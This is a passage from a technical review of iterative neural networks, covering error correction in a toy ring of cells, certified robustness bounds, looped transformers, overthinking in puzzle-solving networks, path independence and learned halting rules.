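None of these inputs contained errors, so the results show that keeping the input available helps, but not what harm it might do when the input is wrong. Labovich's theory also describes only what happens near a fixed point, not how large the basin is or whether the fixed point is correct. One network reached a fixed point on all five sudokus checked and solved 21.0% of the hard puzzles, while another reached a fixed point on only two of the five and solved 37.1%.

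### Five cells in a ring

A ring of five cells is small enough to work out every step by hand. Each cell holds +1 or −1, and the clean input is +1 everywhere. At each step, all cells update at once, each taking the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The input sets only the starting state. The all-plus and all-minus patterns are both fixed points.

| Error | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | One vote over all five cells |
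|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped cell | − + + + + | + + + + + | + + + + + | + |
| Two separate flips | − + − + + | + − + + + | + + + + + | + |
| Two adjacent flips | − − + + + | − − + + + | − − + + + | + |

When two flipped cells have one correct cell between them, the first step repairs both but makes the middle cell wrong, because both its neighbours were wrong. The second step repairs the middle cell. When the two flipped cells are adjacent, each one and its wrong neighbour form a majority of two out of three, so neither ever changes.

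Unlike the one-number linear loop, the ring can remove an error without weakening the signal, because its majority rule discards the minority value instead of rescaling it. The ring also satisfies premise 1, since it corrects one flip in one step and two separate flips in two. But the size of the error doesn't determine whether extra steps will help. Any two flips leave three of the five cells correct, and the ring recovers only if the flips are separate.

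Five of the ten ways to flip two cells are adjacent pairs, which the loop can't repair. An attacker can always choose one of these, so accuracy is 50% against random two-cell errors and 0% against chosen ones. More steps don't help, because the state never changes once an adjacent pair is flipped. A rule that halts the loop when the state stops changing would halt at once, with two cells wrong.

A single-pass layer that takes a majority vote over all five cells gets every case right, since at least three cells are always correct. The loop fails when two adjacent cells are wrong because each cell reads only its two neighbours, and repeating the update doesn't fully make up for those narrow connections.

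Input injection does not help the ring correct errors either. Suppose each cell's original value counts as two extra votes at every step. A single flipped cell then has three wrong votes out of five, its current value and the two from the input, so the loop can no longer correct a single flip. If the original value counts for less than one vote, it never changes an outcome, because the other three votes always produce a majority of at least one. An adjacent pair of flips stays wrong in both cases.

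### What researchers can prove

For some networks, it is possible to prove that no change below a certain size alters the predicted class. Such a proof is a certificate. One kind needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole network, from the input to the class scores. Let $m$ be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. To close the gap, an attacker must move the scores by a Euclidean distance of at least $m/\sqrt{2}$, for instance by lowering one score and raising the other by $m/2$ each. A change $\delta$ to the input moves them by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The class therefore cannot change if

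$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves the version for other norms and shows that $L$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 0.14 for $L = 5$ and 3.5 for $L = 0.2$. Lowering $L$ increases the radius only if the margin shrinks proportionally less. For example, dividing every score by ten divides both $L$ and the margin by ten, so the radius doesn't change.

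Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, built equilibrium networks whose $L$ cannot exceed a value chosen in advance. Their networks solve

$$z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b_z), \qquad y = W_o z + b_y,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity with slope between 0 and 1. They started from monotone equilibrium networks, an earlier design that guarantees exactly one solution by keeping the matrix $2I - W - W^\top$ positive definite, the matrix counterpart of a positive number. If $W$ is a single number, this just means $W < 1$, which is weaker than the contraction condition $|a| < 1$. For example, $h = -3h + x$ has the solution $x/4$, although repeating the update $h \leftarrow -3h + x$ overshoots by more each time. A solver can still find the solution by moving only part of the way at each step.

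To limit the sensitivity as well, Revay and colleagues require

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}W_o^\top W_o - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda \succ 0$$

for some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries, where $\succ 0$ means positive definite. This guarantees that the output changes by at most $\gamma$ times the change in the input. They construct $W$ from unrestricted parameters in such a way that the condition always holds, so training takes about as long as for other equilibrium networks.

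They tested the networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of digits misclassified. An attack's size is the Euclidean length of the change it makes to the image.

| Equilibrium network | Preset bound $\gamma$ | Clean images | Attack up to 5 | Attack up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 2.08 | 48.75 | 77.9 |
| Monotone | none | 2.04 | 55.8 | 88.6 |
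| Lipschitz-bounded | 5 | 1.81 | 46.4 | 95.4 |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 1 | 2.36 | 19.4 | 85.5 |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 0.2 | 7.41 | 14.4 | 42.6 |

Compared with the monotone network, the strictest bound more than tripled the error on clean digits and cut the error under the smaller attack to about a quarter. On photographs of house numbers, a bound of 2 raised the clean error from 19.5% to 22.75% and lowered the error under the larger attack from 72% to 56%.

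Only the bound is proven. The errors under attack come from a fast gradient method, which is a weak attack, so the true errors may be higher. The table also gives a reason for caution, because the unconstrained network did better than the monotone network under both attacks, even though its measured sensitivity was at least 239, compared with 7.75 for the monotone network. Perhaps its very sensitive regions are rare, or perhaps the attack failed to exploit them.

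A unique fixed point alone does not make a network robust. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) tested a monotone network on the first 100 MNIST test images. When every pixel could change by up to 0.1, none of the paper's three certification methods certified any image. A gradient attack succeeded on 85% of the images, and it is unknown whether the network was robust on the other 15%. The most powerful certification method took about 1,350 seconds per image.

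Larger images are harder still. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, note that Lipschitz certificates can shrink to almost nothing on datasets such as ImageNet. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s$, the most common class has probability at least $p_A$, and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. No change shorter than

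$$R = \frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can then alter the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16. Because the probabilities are estimates from random samples, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

Smoothing typically runs the network on more than 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For a standard equilibrium network, this took 12.89 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 88.33 seconds on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues made it up to seven times faster by starting each run from the final state of the previous one. This works because the network's repeated updates remove most of the effect of the starting state. Some of the effect remains, so they repeat a sample of the runs from the usual starting state and reduce the certified radius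 to allow for any discrepancies.

None of these certificates relies on repeated updates. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, and the bounds of Revay and colleagues also cover ordinary multilayer and residual networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks that provide a certificate with a single forward pass. Gao and colleagues report that equilibrium networks without such protection have vulnerabilities similar to those of ordinary networks.

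### Mixing old and new states

Moving only part of the way at each step can also limit errors in a looped language model. In a standard looped transformer, the output of the shared block replaces the previous state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Looped Transformer*, mix the two instead:

$$h(k+1) = (1-\eta_k)\,h(k) + \eta_k\,f(h(k)), \qquad \eta_k = \frac{1}{K-k}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

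With $K = 8$ loops, the weight on the new output rises from 1/8 to 1. The input enters only as the starting state $h(0)$, but later states keep a direct share of it, which falls from 7/8 after the first loop to 1/8 after the seventh. The mixing therefore acts somewhat like an input injection that fades out.

Suppose that $f$ can multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$. When $L$ is greater than 1, the worst-case growth of a starting error over $K$ loops is $L^K$ with replacement, but only proportional to $K^{L-1}$ with mixing. For $L = 2$ and eight loops, the error can grow at most 256-fold with replacement and 9-fold with mixing. When $f$ is a contraction ($L < 1$), replacement removes starting errors faster. For $L = 0.5$ and eight loops, replacement leaves at most 0.4% of the error, while mixing can leave about 20%.

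Li and colleagues trained both models with the same data and initial weights, using three layers looped eight times and 278 million parameters. They first added Gaussian noise to the starting state, and the final state moved less in the mixing model at every noise level they tried. But they measured this before the last normalisation, which rescales the state, and the standard model's states were much larger by then. Its states had grown to about five times the size they were after the first loop, while the mixing model's had shrunk to about two thirds. The smaller movement could partly reflect this difference in scale, so it doesn't establish that the mixing model's predictions were more robust.

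They then added fresh noise at every loop and measured the predictions directly. With noise half as large as the block's output, the loss on a standard text collection rose by 0.61 nats per token in the mixing model and 2.86 in the standard one. This multiplied perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, by about 1.8 in the mixing model and about 17 in the standard one. Part of the mixing model's advantage comes from where the noise enters. The model multiplies noise in the block's output by $\eta_k$ before it reaches the next state, so only an eighth of the first loop's noise gets through. When they added the noise after the mixing, the mixing model still did better overall, but by less.

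Noise that changes at every step is also easier to resist than a constant error in the input. In the one-number loop with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 at every step produces a long-run error with standard deviation 0.115, because positive and negative values partly cancel. A constant input error of 0.1 produces a long-run error of 0.2. Under input injection, the adversarial change to an image is a constant error chosen by an attacker. Li and colleagues tested only random noise, and compared their model with another looped model instead of a single-pass one.

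Perplexity also rose when the models ran for more loops than in training. Between eight and 32 loops, it rose from 10.82 to 17.72 with mixing and from 11.08 to 57.72 without. Mixing made the extra loops much less harmful, but they still moved both models away from the right answer, even without any added noise.

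## Harder problems: when extra steps help and when they hurt

Li and colleagues' language models got worse when they ran for more loops than in training, but some networks that solve puzzles get better. Puzzles are well suited to testing whether extra steps help because an experimenter can often generate them at any size and check every answer. Most of the experiments use unaltered inputs, so they mainly test premises 1 and 3, that some inputs need more steps than others and that extra steps move the state towards the right answer.

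### From small puzzles to large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained residual networks on easy versions of three tasks and tested them on harder ones. In the prefix-sum task, each output bit indicates whether the input so far contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings 40 or 44. In the maze task, the network marks the shortest path. The training mazes were 9-by-9 and the test mazes 13-by-13. In the chess task, the network finds the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates their difficulty from players' results. An answer counted only if it was completely correct.

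The recurrent and single-pass networks differed only in whether their residual blocks shared weights, and neither had input injection. At equal depth, weight sharing helped a little. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 31.0% of the 40-bit strings and the single-pass networks solved 24.8%. On the larger mazes, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% and the single-pass networks 22.5%. Extra steps at test time helped much more. With them, recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings. Maze networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 steps and more than 70% in 25. The gains on chess were modest.

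Adding layers to the single-pass networks did not have the same effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some with up to 528 layers, and none solved more than 53% of the 40-bit strings or 27% of the 44-bit ones. A recurrent network that runs for 30 steps can be unrolled into a deep single-pass network with the same accuracy, so suitable weights exist, but training distinct layers on 32-bit strings didn't produce them.

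Schwarzschild and colleagues took each recurrent network's answer from the step at which the network was most confident, and the recurrent scores depend on this favourable choice. Answers from later steps could be worse. One maze network found the correct path at step 7, kept it for two steps, and then got a few pixels wrong.

### Overthinking and the progressive loss

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) showed that the problem, which they called overthinking, becomes severe in longer runs. Recurrent networks like those of Schwarzschild and colleagues solved most 13-by-13 mazes after about 40 steps, but their accuracy collapsed when they ran for much longer.

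Bansal and colleagues changed both the architecture and the training. They added input injection by joining the original puzzle to the state at every step, with a convolutional layer to bring the result back to the state's usual shape. They also added a progressive loss, which discourages a network from learning updates that work only at a particular step. With a maximum of $m = 30$ steps, each training update goes as follows:

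1. Choose a random number $n$ from 0 to $m-1$, and another, $k$, from 1 to $m-n$.
2. Run the network for $n$ steps without recording gradients.
3. Run it for $k$ more steps with gradients, and compute the loss of the resulting answer, $L_{\text{prog}}$.
4. Run it again from the beginning for all $m$ steps, and compute the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{max}}$.
5. Adjust the weights to lower $L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{max}} + \alpha L_{\text{prog}}$.

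If $n = 12$ and $k = 7$, for example, the network must get from its own state at step 12 to the solution in seven steps, and the gradient of $L_{\text{prog}}$ covers only those seven. The state at step 12 may contain errors, so the network is trained to correct them. It also can't rely on the step count, because the same state may have to lead to the answer in two steps or in fifteen. The best weight $\alpha$ was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and only 0.01 for mazes.

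The table gives the percentage of test problems each kind of network solved at its best number of steps. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings, 9-by-9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, and the chess test used the next 100,000 easiest.

| Network | 512-bit prefix sums | 59-by-59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Recurrent | 0 | 0 | 78.8 |
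| Recurrent, progressive loss | 11.3 | 0 | 82.3 |
| Recurrent, input injection | 96.2 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Recurrent, both | 97.1 | 97.3 | 82.7 |

Input injection accounted for most of the improvement on prefix sums and mazes. The progressive loss roughly halved the steps needed to reach peak accuracy on prefix sums, from 466 to 237, and made the maze results much more consistent between training runs. On chess, the networks reached similar peak accuracies but differed in overthinking. The recurrent networks that lacked either change lost accuracy after about 70 steps, while those with both kept it.

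When Bansal and colleagues replaced the random starting point in the progressive loss with a fixed $n = 0$, accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97.1% to 90.3%. All these averages exclude networks that solved less than 99% of their training problems, including about half the chess networks, so the method is less dependable than the table suggests.

The maze networks could solve mazes much larger than 59 by 59. They solved 74 of 100 mazes that were 201 by 201, and got a single pixel wrong in another 20. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801-by-801 maze that a network solved in 20,000 steps after training with at most 30 steps.

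They then disturbed the state while the networks worked on 13-by-13 mazes. They added Gaussian noise to it, replaced it with zeros, or swapped it at step 50 for the state from another maze. Networks without injection solved no mazes after any of these changes. Networks with injection and the progressive loss still solved practically all of them, taking about 0.5 to 7 extra steps on average. This fits the one-number loop with $|a| < 1$, in which an error in the state dies out. The injected input was correct throughout, so these networks always had the right maze to work from.

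### Path independence

A network is path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. For example, the update $h \leftarrow (h+1)/2$ is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting value. The update $h \leftarrow h + 1$ is not, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed that this property largely determines whether a network can use extra steps on harder problems.

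To measure path independence, researchers run the network on several inputs from the usual starting state, normally zero, and record the end states. They then run each input again, starting from the end state of a different input. The asymptotic alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the two end states for each input. It equals 1 when the two end states point in the same direction for every input. Without input injection, a path-independent network's end state would not depend on its input.

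Anil and colleagues trained networks on prefix-sum and maze problems, varying the depth, solver, gradient method and other settings. Networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate if they ran for enough steps at test time. When path-dependent networks ran for longer, they got worse even on problems of the size they were trained on.

Good training could produce both path independence and accuracy without one causing the other. Anil and colleagues therefore retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with changes meant to alter path independence directly. In one version, half the training examples started from random noise instead of zero. In another, the number of steps varied at random during training. Both changes raised alignment scores and accuracy, including on longer strings. Penalizing the networks when different starts led to similar end states lowered both.

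These interventions are better evidence than the correlation, but they don't fully isolate path independence. Varying the number of steps resembles part of the progressive loss and could help for reasons unrelated to path independence. A penalty that pushes end states apart could damage a network's computation in several ways. Still, the agreement between three quite different interventions makes the proposed explanation more plausible.

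Path independence doesn't require the state to stop moving. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states that differed between two solvers, yet it solved 99.98% of mazes with one solver and 99.97% with the other. Some networks trained with only five layers were inaccurate and far from settling at that depth, but became perfectly accurate when run for many more steps.

Anil and colleagues also searched for "adversarial" starting states, ones that would make the networks fail. A path-dependent maze network went from 87% accuracy to 0%, while a path-independent one stayed at 100%. Unlike in the attacks on images described earlier, the attacker could choose any starting state, however large, but could not change the maze. In an ordinary white-box attack on an image classifier, the attacker changes the image and the defender sets the starting state.

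### When a puzzle is too easy

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Ge and Liao's main example of adaptive depth, shows overthinking on problems much easier than those in training. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the model on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very difficult 9-by-9 sudokus, where it solves 55% of the test puzzles. They note that the training and test puzzles are equally hard. A high score therefore shows that a network can solve new hard puzzles, but not that it can generalise from easy puzzles to hard ones.

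The model runs in segments, each of which passes the state through the same module. During training, each segment has its own loss, whose gradient covers only that segment. The justification for limiting the gradient this way depends on the assumption that a solved puzzle corresponds to a fixed point. If so, the model should keep a correct answer once it reaches one, and it did on the difficult test puzzles.

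Ren and Liu then gave the model sudokus that were complete except for one row or one cell. Its answer remained stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. It often filled in the blanks correctly within a few segments and then changed the grid to a wrong one. Sometimes it never produced a correct grid, even with only one cell to fill.

They attribute this to the training data, in which every puzzle was very hard, so the model had little training in staying near a finished solution. To test this explanation, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden cells filled in. With the same architecture and number of steps, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

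In their measurements, the loss averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, but refinement is less gradual on a single puzzle. There, the loss usually drops quickly at first, stays almost level for many segments, and then either falls to zero within a segment or two or never reaches it. In some of the failures, the model had settled at a false fixed point, a wrong grid that further updates left unchanged. Extra steps don't help in those cases, just as they don't correct two adjacent wrong cells in the ring of five.

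Running the model several times in slightly different ways worked better. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits, for instance by swapping every 3 and 7, had the model solve the new puzzle, and then reversed the relabelling. They also used ten versions of the model saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Relabelling alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Combining it with the saved versions and the easier training puzzles raised accuracy to 96.9%.

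### Where 99.8% on Sudoku-Extreme comes from

The Tiny Recursive Model simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to one small network that updates two states. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, started from this design and reached 99.8% on Sudoku-Extreme, where a 64-layer single-pass network scored 2.6%. They trained with at most 16 iterations, each applying 42 blocks' worth of computation, and ran up to 1,024 iterations at test time. The sequence of changes they tested shows that extra steps explain only a small part of the difference between the two scores.

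| Network or change | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 distinct blocks, each used once | 2.6 | |
| 2 shared blocks, used 21 times | 32.6 | 30.0 |
| 16 times as many steps, with segmented training | 74.7 | 42.1 |
| Two states updated at different rates | 76.5 | 1.8 |
| Learned halting during training | 84.8 | 8.3 |
| Random starting states in training | 86.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise at every step in training | 86.4 | 0.4 |
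| 64 iterations at test time instead of 16 | 93.0 | 6.6 |
| 128 restarts for each puzzle | 99.8 | 6.8 |

Each gain depends partly on the order of the changes, so the table shows only roughly how much each change contributed. Still, 83.8 of the 97.2 points came before the network ran longer at test time than in training.

The single-pass network at the top solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so it had enough capacity to fit the data but did not generalise. It used the same amount of computation as the network with two shared blocks but had 21 times as many parameters. Having too many parameters isn't the whole explanation, because a much smaller four-layer single-pass network scored only 1.8%. The amount of repetition seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues divided the same 42 block applications in several ways, accuracy was 3.3% with 21 blocks used twice, 4.8% with six blocks used seven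 times, and 32.6% with two blocks used 21 times.

The gain of 42.1 points comes from both more computation and a better training method. In segmented training, the network runs for one segment, updates its weights, and continues from its current state. The gradient doesn't go back into earlier segments. Accuracy was 51.8% with the same number of steps but a loss only on the final answer, and 47.1% with losses along the whole run but a single weight update at the end. Segmented training and the progressive loss both train the network to continue from states it produced itself.

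For the restarts, Huang and colleagues began 128 runs from different random states and kept the one whose state was changing least at the end. This rule doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In the Tiny Recursive Model without their training changes, it could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs had settled on wrong grids. A state that has nearly stopped changing is a sign of correctness only if training has made correct solutions easier to settle on than wrong ones.

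The 99.8% score came from 64 iterations with 128 restarts, although the abstract connects the score above 99% with unrolling the network to more than 40,000 layers, or 1,024 iterations. On a random subset of 2,048 puzzles, a single run scored 84.3% at 16 iterations, 90.9% at 64, 94.6% at 256 and 96.1% at 1,024, so each fourfold increase added less than the one before. Most puzzles didn't need the full run. With a learned halting rule, the network averaged only 59 of the 1,024 iterations and still scored 95.3%, which is good evidence for premise 1.

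On the subset, 64 iterations with 128 restarts scored 97.9%, or about 43 wrong answers, whereas an error rate of 0.2% would give about four. About 43 errors are too many to be chance in a random sample, so the two tests probably differed in something other than the choice of puzzles.

Training mattered more on a set of 30-by-30 mazes, each with one shortest path. Random starting states and noise in training raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2%. Running for 64 iterations raised it to 88.9%, and restarts raised it to 93.0%. In both the Sudoku and maze tests, the training and test problems are similarly difficult, so neither tests the jump from small to large problems that Bansal and colleagues studied.

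### More rounds or a larger input

A 59-by-59 maze is larger than a 9-by-9 one and also tends to need more steps, because its paths are longer. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) separated size from the number of steps a problem needs. In one task, the network had to decide which points of a graph can be reached from a given point. The researchers could make this harder by adding points, or by keeping 16 points and lengthening the paths. Networks that did well on the training sizes failed on larger graphs, but some could handle longer paths at the original size.

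The only direct test of whether extra steps do extra work is to lengthen the paths while keeping the graph the same size. Enlarging the graph also tests whether the network's learned operation works at another size. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, which probably helped Bansal and colleagues' networks move from small mazes to large ones. Their changes improved results much less on chess, the only one of their tasks with a fixed board size, than on strings and mazes.

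The main experiments by Viakhirev and colleagues used three tasks whose problems get harder while staying the same size: sudokus with more blank cells, 16-point graphs with longer paths, and additions of 32-bit numbers with longer runs of carrying. The networks ran for 16 steps in training, on 800 examples at each easy level, and for up to 128 steps in testing. For each trained network, the researchers measured the average rate $\lambda$ at which nearby states moved apart, where a small difference changes by a factor of about $e^{\lambda}$ per step. They called a network settling if $\lambda$ was below −0.05, drifting if it was above 0.05, and marginal in between.

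The results at the first level harder than training varied by task:

- On sudoku, the settling networks with their recommended design went from 19% at 16 steps to 34% with more.
- On graphs, the settling networks solved 92% and stayed there as the number of steps increased.
- On addition, a looped transformer solved 95% at 32 steps but only 5% at 128, and was marginal. A network modelled on the Tiny Recursive Model settled and solved 82%.

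Extra steps can improve an answer for a while and then ruin it, so a test at one step count can be misleading. The looped transformer did better than the settling network at 32 steps, twice its training number, but had almost completely failed at 128.

Viakhirev and colleagues could change this behaviour with one term in the training loss that penalises how far the state moves in the last training step. When they removed the term from their sudoku design, $\lambda$ rose from −0.06 to +0.10, meaning that a small difference between states grew by about 10% per step instead of shrinking by about 6%. Accuracy on the harder puzzles fell from 34% to 3%. Adding the term to another recurrent network made its results on addition stable as well.

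They also prove a condition under which extra steps can't change an answer. Let $\delta_u$ be the distance the state moves at step $u$, and let $\mu$ be the distance from the state at step $t$ to the nearest state with a different answer. If

$$\sum_{u \ge t} \delta_u < \mu,$$

the state can never travel far enough to change the answer. Suppose it moves 0.1 in the next step and half as far in each step after that. It can then move at most 0.2 in total, so an answer with $\mu = 0.3$ is permanent. Viakhirev and colleagues call this depth-safety. Other work may describe the same property as robustness, but in this context it means tolerance of extra steps, not of noise or an attack.

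A depth-safe network can still give wrong answers. The sudoku network that settled most strongly lacked the connections along rows, columns and boxes, and solved none of the harder puzzles. Training data could also matter as much as how the state changed from step to step. When Viakhirev and colleagues trained their recommended design with transformed copies of the training puzzles added, it still settled, but its accuracy on the harder puzzles fell from 34% to 5%. The same kind of addition raised the accuracy of their version of the Tiny Recursive Model from 0% to 16%.

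### From clean puzzles to altered inputs

A small change to a puzzle usually changes its answer, whereas fog doesn't change what a photograph shows. Flipping one bit in a prefix-sum string reverses every output bit from that position on. Bansal and colleagues flipped a bit of the injected input after 50 steps, when their networks had already solved the original string, and the networks with injection moved to the correct answer for the new string. These networks also corrected their maze solutions when the goal moved two cells.

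A good puzzle solver should do this. But if the flipped bit were a transmission error, the extra steps would have helped the network replace the intended answer with a wrong one. Path independence does not protect the network either, because it removes only the influence of the starting state, and an attacker controls the input.

Ren and Liu's relabelled sudokus are closer to a robustness test, because swapping two digits throughout a puzzle doesn't change its logic. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had seen such transformations in training, yet it solved some versions of a puzzle and failed on others, which is why voting across versions raised its accuracy by 18 points. An attacker could look for changes that lead the network to a false fixed point, where its state settles as if the answer were correct.

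Tolerance of extra steps still matters for corrupted images, because a network that collapses when run for more steps than in training can't use extra steps to classify a blurred photograph. Anil and colleagues tested one such task, training networks on slightly blurred handwritten digits and then having them classify heavily blurred ones. They report that path independence was strongly correlated with accuracy in image classification too. This gives premise 2 some support, but only for one corruption of simple images, and the networks had already seen a milder form of that corruption in training.

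## How a network decides when to stop

An iterative network gains little from its ability to run longer if it stops too soon on a blurred photograph. If it runs too long, its accuracy may fall, a problem known as overthinking. Premise 4 says that the network can detect when it needs more steps. This held in Huang and colleagues' sudoku tests, where a learned halting rule solved more puzzles than a fixed number of iterations with about the same average computation. Corrupted and adversarial images are a harder test because the halting rule has to work from the same altered image that misleads the classifier.

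### Rules based on confidence

The simplest halting rules come from early-exit networks. These are single-pass networks with extra classifiers, or exits, after some of the intermediate layers. They don't reuse weights, but after each exit they face the same choice as an iterative network after each step. One rule is to stop when the largest class probability exceeds a threshold. Another is to stop when the entropy of the class probabilities $p_c$ falls below one:

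$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when both have probability 0.5, and 0.06 when one has probability 0.99. With a threshold of 0.3, the network would continue in the first case and stop in the second. A "patience" rule stops the network once several exits in a row predict the same class. Under these rules, an input counts as difficult while the network is uncertain or keeps changing its answer.

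### Learned halting scores

Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, lets a network learn when to stop. At each step, the network computes a halting score between 0 and 1 from its state. It stops when the scores add up to at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The final state is a weighted average of the states from all steps. Each step's weight is its score, except that the last step gets the weight needed to bring the total to 1.

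Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the state is a single number.

| Step | State | Halting score | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so the network stops there. Its final state is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4.1$. The readout uses 4.1 rather than the step 3 state of 5, so the early states still influence the answer.

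Training also needs a cost that discourages long runs. In the version that Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, describe, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \tau \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the halting score at step $t$, $N$ is the last step, and $\tau$ sets the reward for stopping early. In the example, the sum is 0.5. If training raised the first two scores to 0.3 and 0.4, the sum would be 0.7 and the loss would fall by $0.2\tau$. The early scores therefore tend to rise until the network stops a step sooner, unless this makes its answers too much worse.

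The number of steps can depend more on $\tau$ than on the input, even though low scores are meant to mark a difficult input. Tran and colleagues trained a recurrent image classifier called Conv-GRU with this rule and tested it on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. It stopped after 3 steps with $\tau = 0.5$ and after about 18 with $\tau = 0.0002$, and the counts barely varied among the 15 corruption types. Their own design, Conv-LiGRU, stopped after 2 steps even with the smaller $\tau$.

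PonderNet (2021) replaces the cost per step with a target distribution over stopping steps. At step $t$, the network computes $e_t$, the probability of stopping there if it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step $t$ is then

$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j),$$

and the last permitted step takes whatever probability remains. If $e_t$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 at the first three steps, then $q_t$ is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.36, which leaves 0.09 for later steps. Training minimises

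$$\sum_t q_t\,\ell_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss of the answer at step $t$. The second term measures how far $q$ is from a chosen target distribution $\pi$, for instance one that favours early steps. In looped transformers, a common rule is to stop when the accumulated probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the network in the example stops at step 3.

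### Watching the state or a side task

A network can also stop when the change in its state, $\|h(t) - h(t-1)\|$, falls below a tolerance, as the simplest equilibrium solver does. Under this rule, an input counts as difficult as long as the state is still changing. But Tran and colleagues found that the state of Conv-GRU had almost stopped changing after about 20 steps while its classification loss kept rising. Slow drift could explain this, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

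They therefore chose the number of steps by accuracy on a side task. During training, the program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify both the object and the rotation. Because the program knows the rotation, it can check that answer without a human label. At test time, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole test set for up to 100 steps.
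2. After each step, count the correct rotation answers.
3. Take the object predictions from the step with the most correct rotation answers.

This method sets one number of steps for a whole test set, so it can adjust to heavy noise across the set but not to a single hard photograph. It also relies on rotation and object recognition being difficult at the same steps. For one noisy picture of a cat, the network's confidence in the label "cat" rose with each step, but it wrongly classified the upright picture as rotated by 270 degrees.

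On the most severe corruptions, Conv-GRU scored 51.5% with this method. It scored 52.5% at the best step for each corruption type, and 50.6% when trained with Adaptive Computation Time and the smaller $\tau$. The 0.9-point advantage over Adaptive Computation Time may not come from the choice of step, because the networks were trained separately.

### Confident errors and stable errors

The correct label isn't available at test time, so these stopping rules all rely on a substitute for it. An altered image can make the network confident in a wrong answer, or leave it in a wrong state that further updates don't change.

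| Rule | Sign of difficulty | Confident wrong answer | Stable wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or entropy | Uncertain class probabilities | Stops immediately | Stops if confident, otherwise runs to the limit |
| Patience | Changing answers | Stops if the answer persists | Stops after a few repeats |
| Adaptive Computation Time | Low halting scores | Stops early if the scores are high too | Stops once the scores add up |
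| PonderNet | Low stopping probabilities | Stops early if these probabilities are high too | Stops once the probabilities add up |
| State change | Large movement of the state | Runs until the state settles | Stops |
| Rotation task | Wrong rotation answers | Misses the error if the rotation is clear | Finds no reason to prefer another step |

A state that no longer changes gets the same halting score at every step. If that score is 0.1, Adaptive Computation Time stops after ten steps, whether the state is right or wrong.

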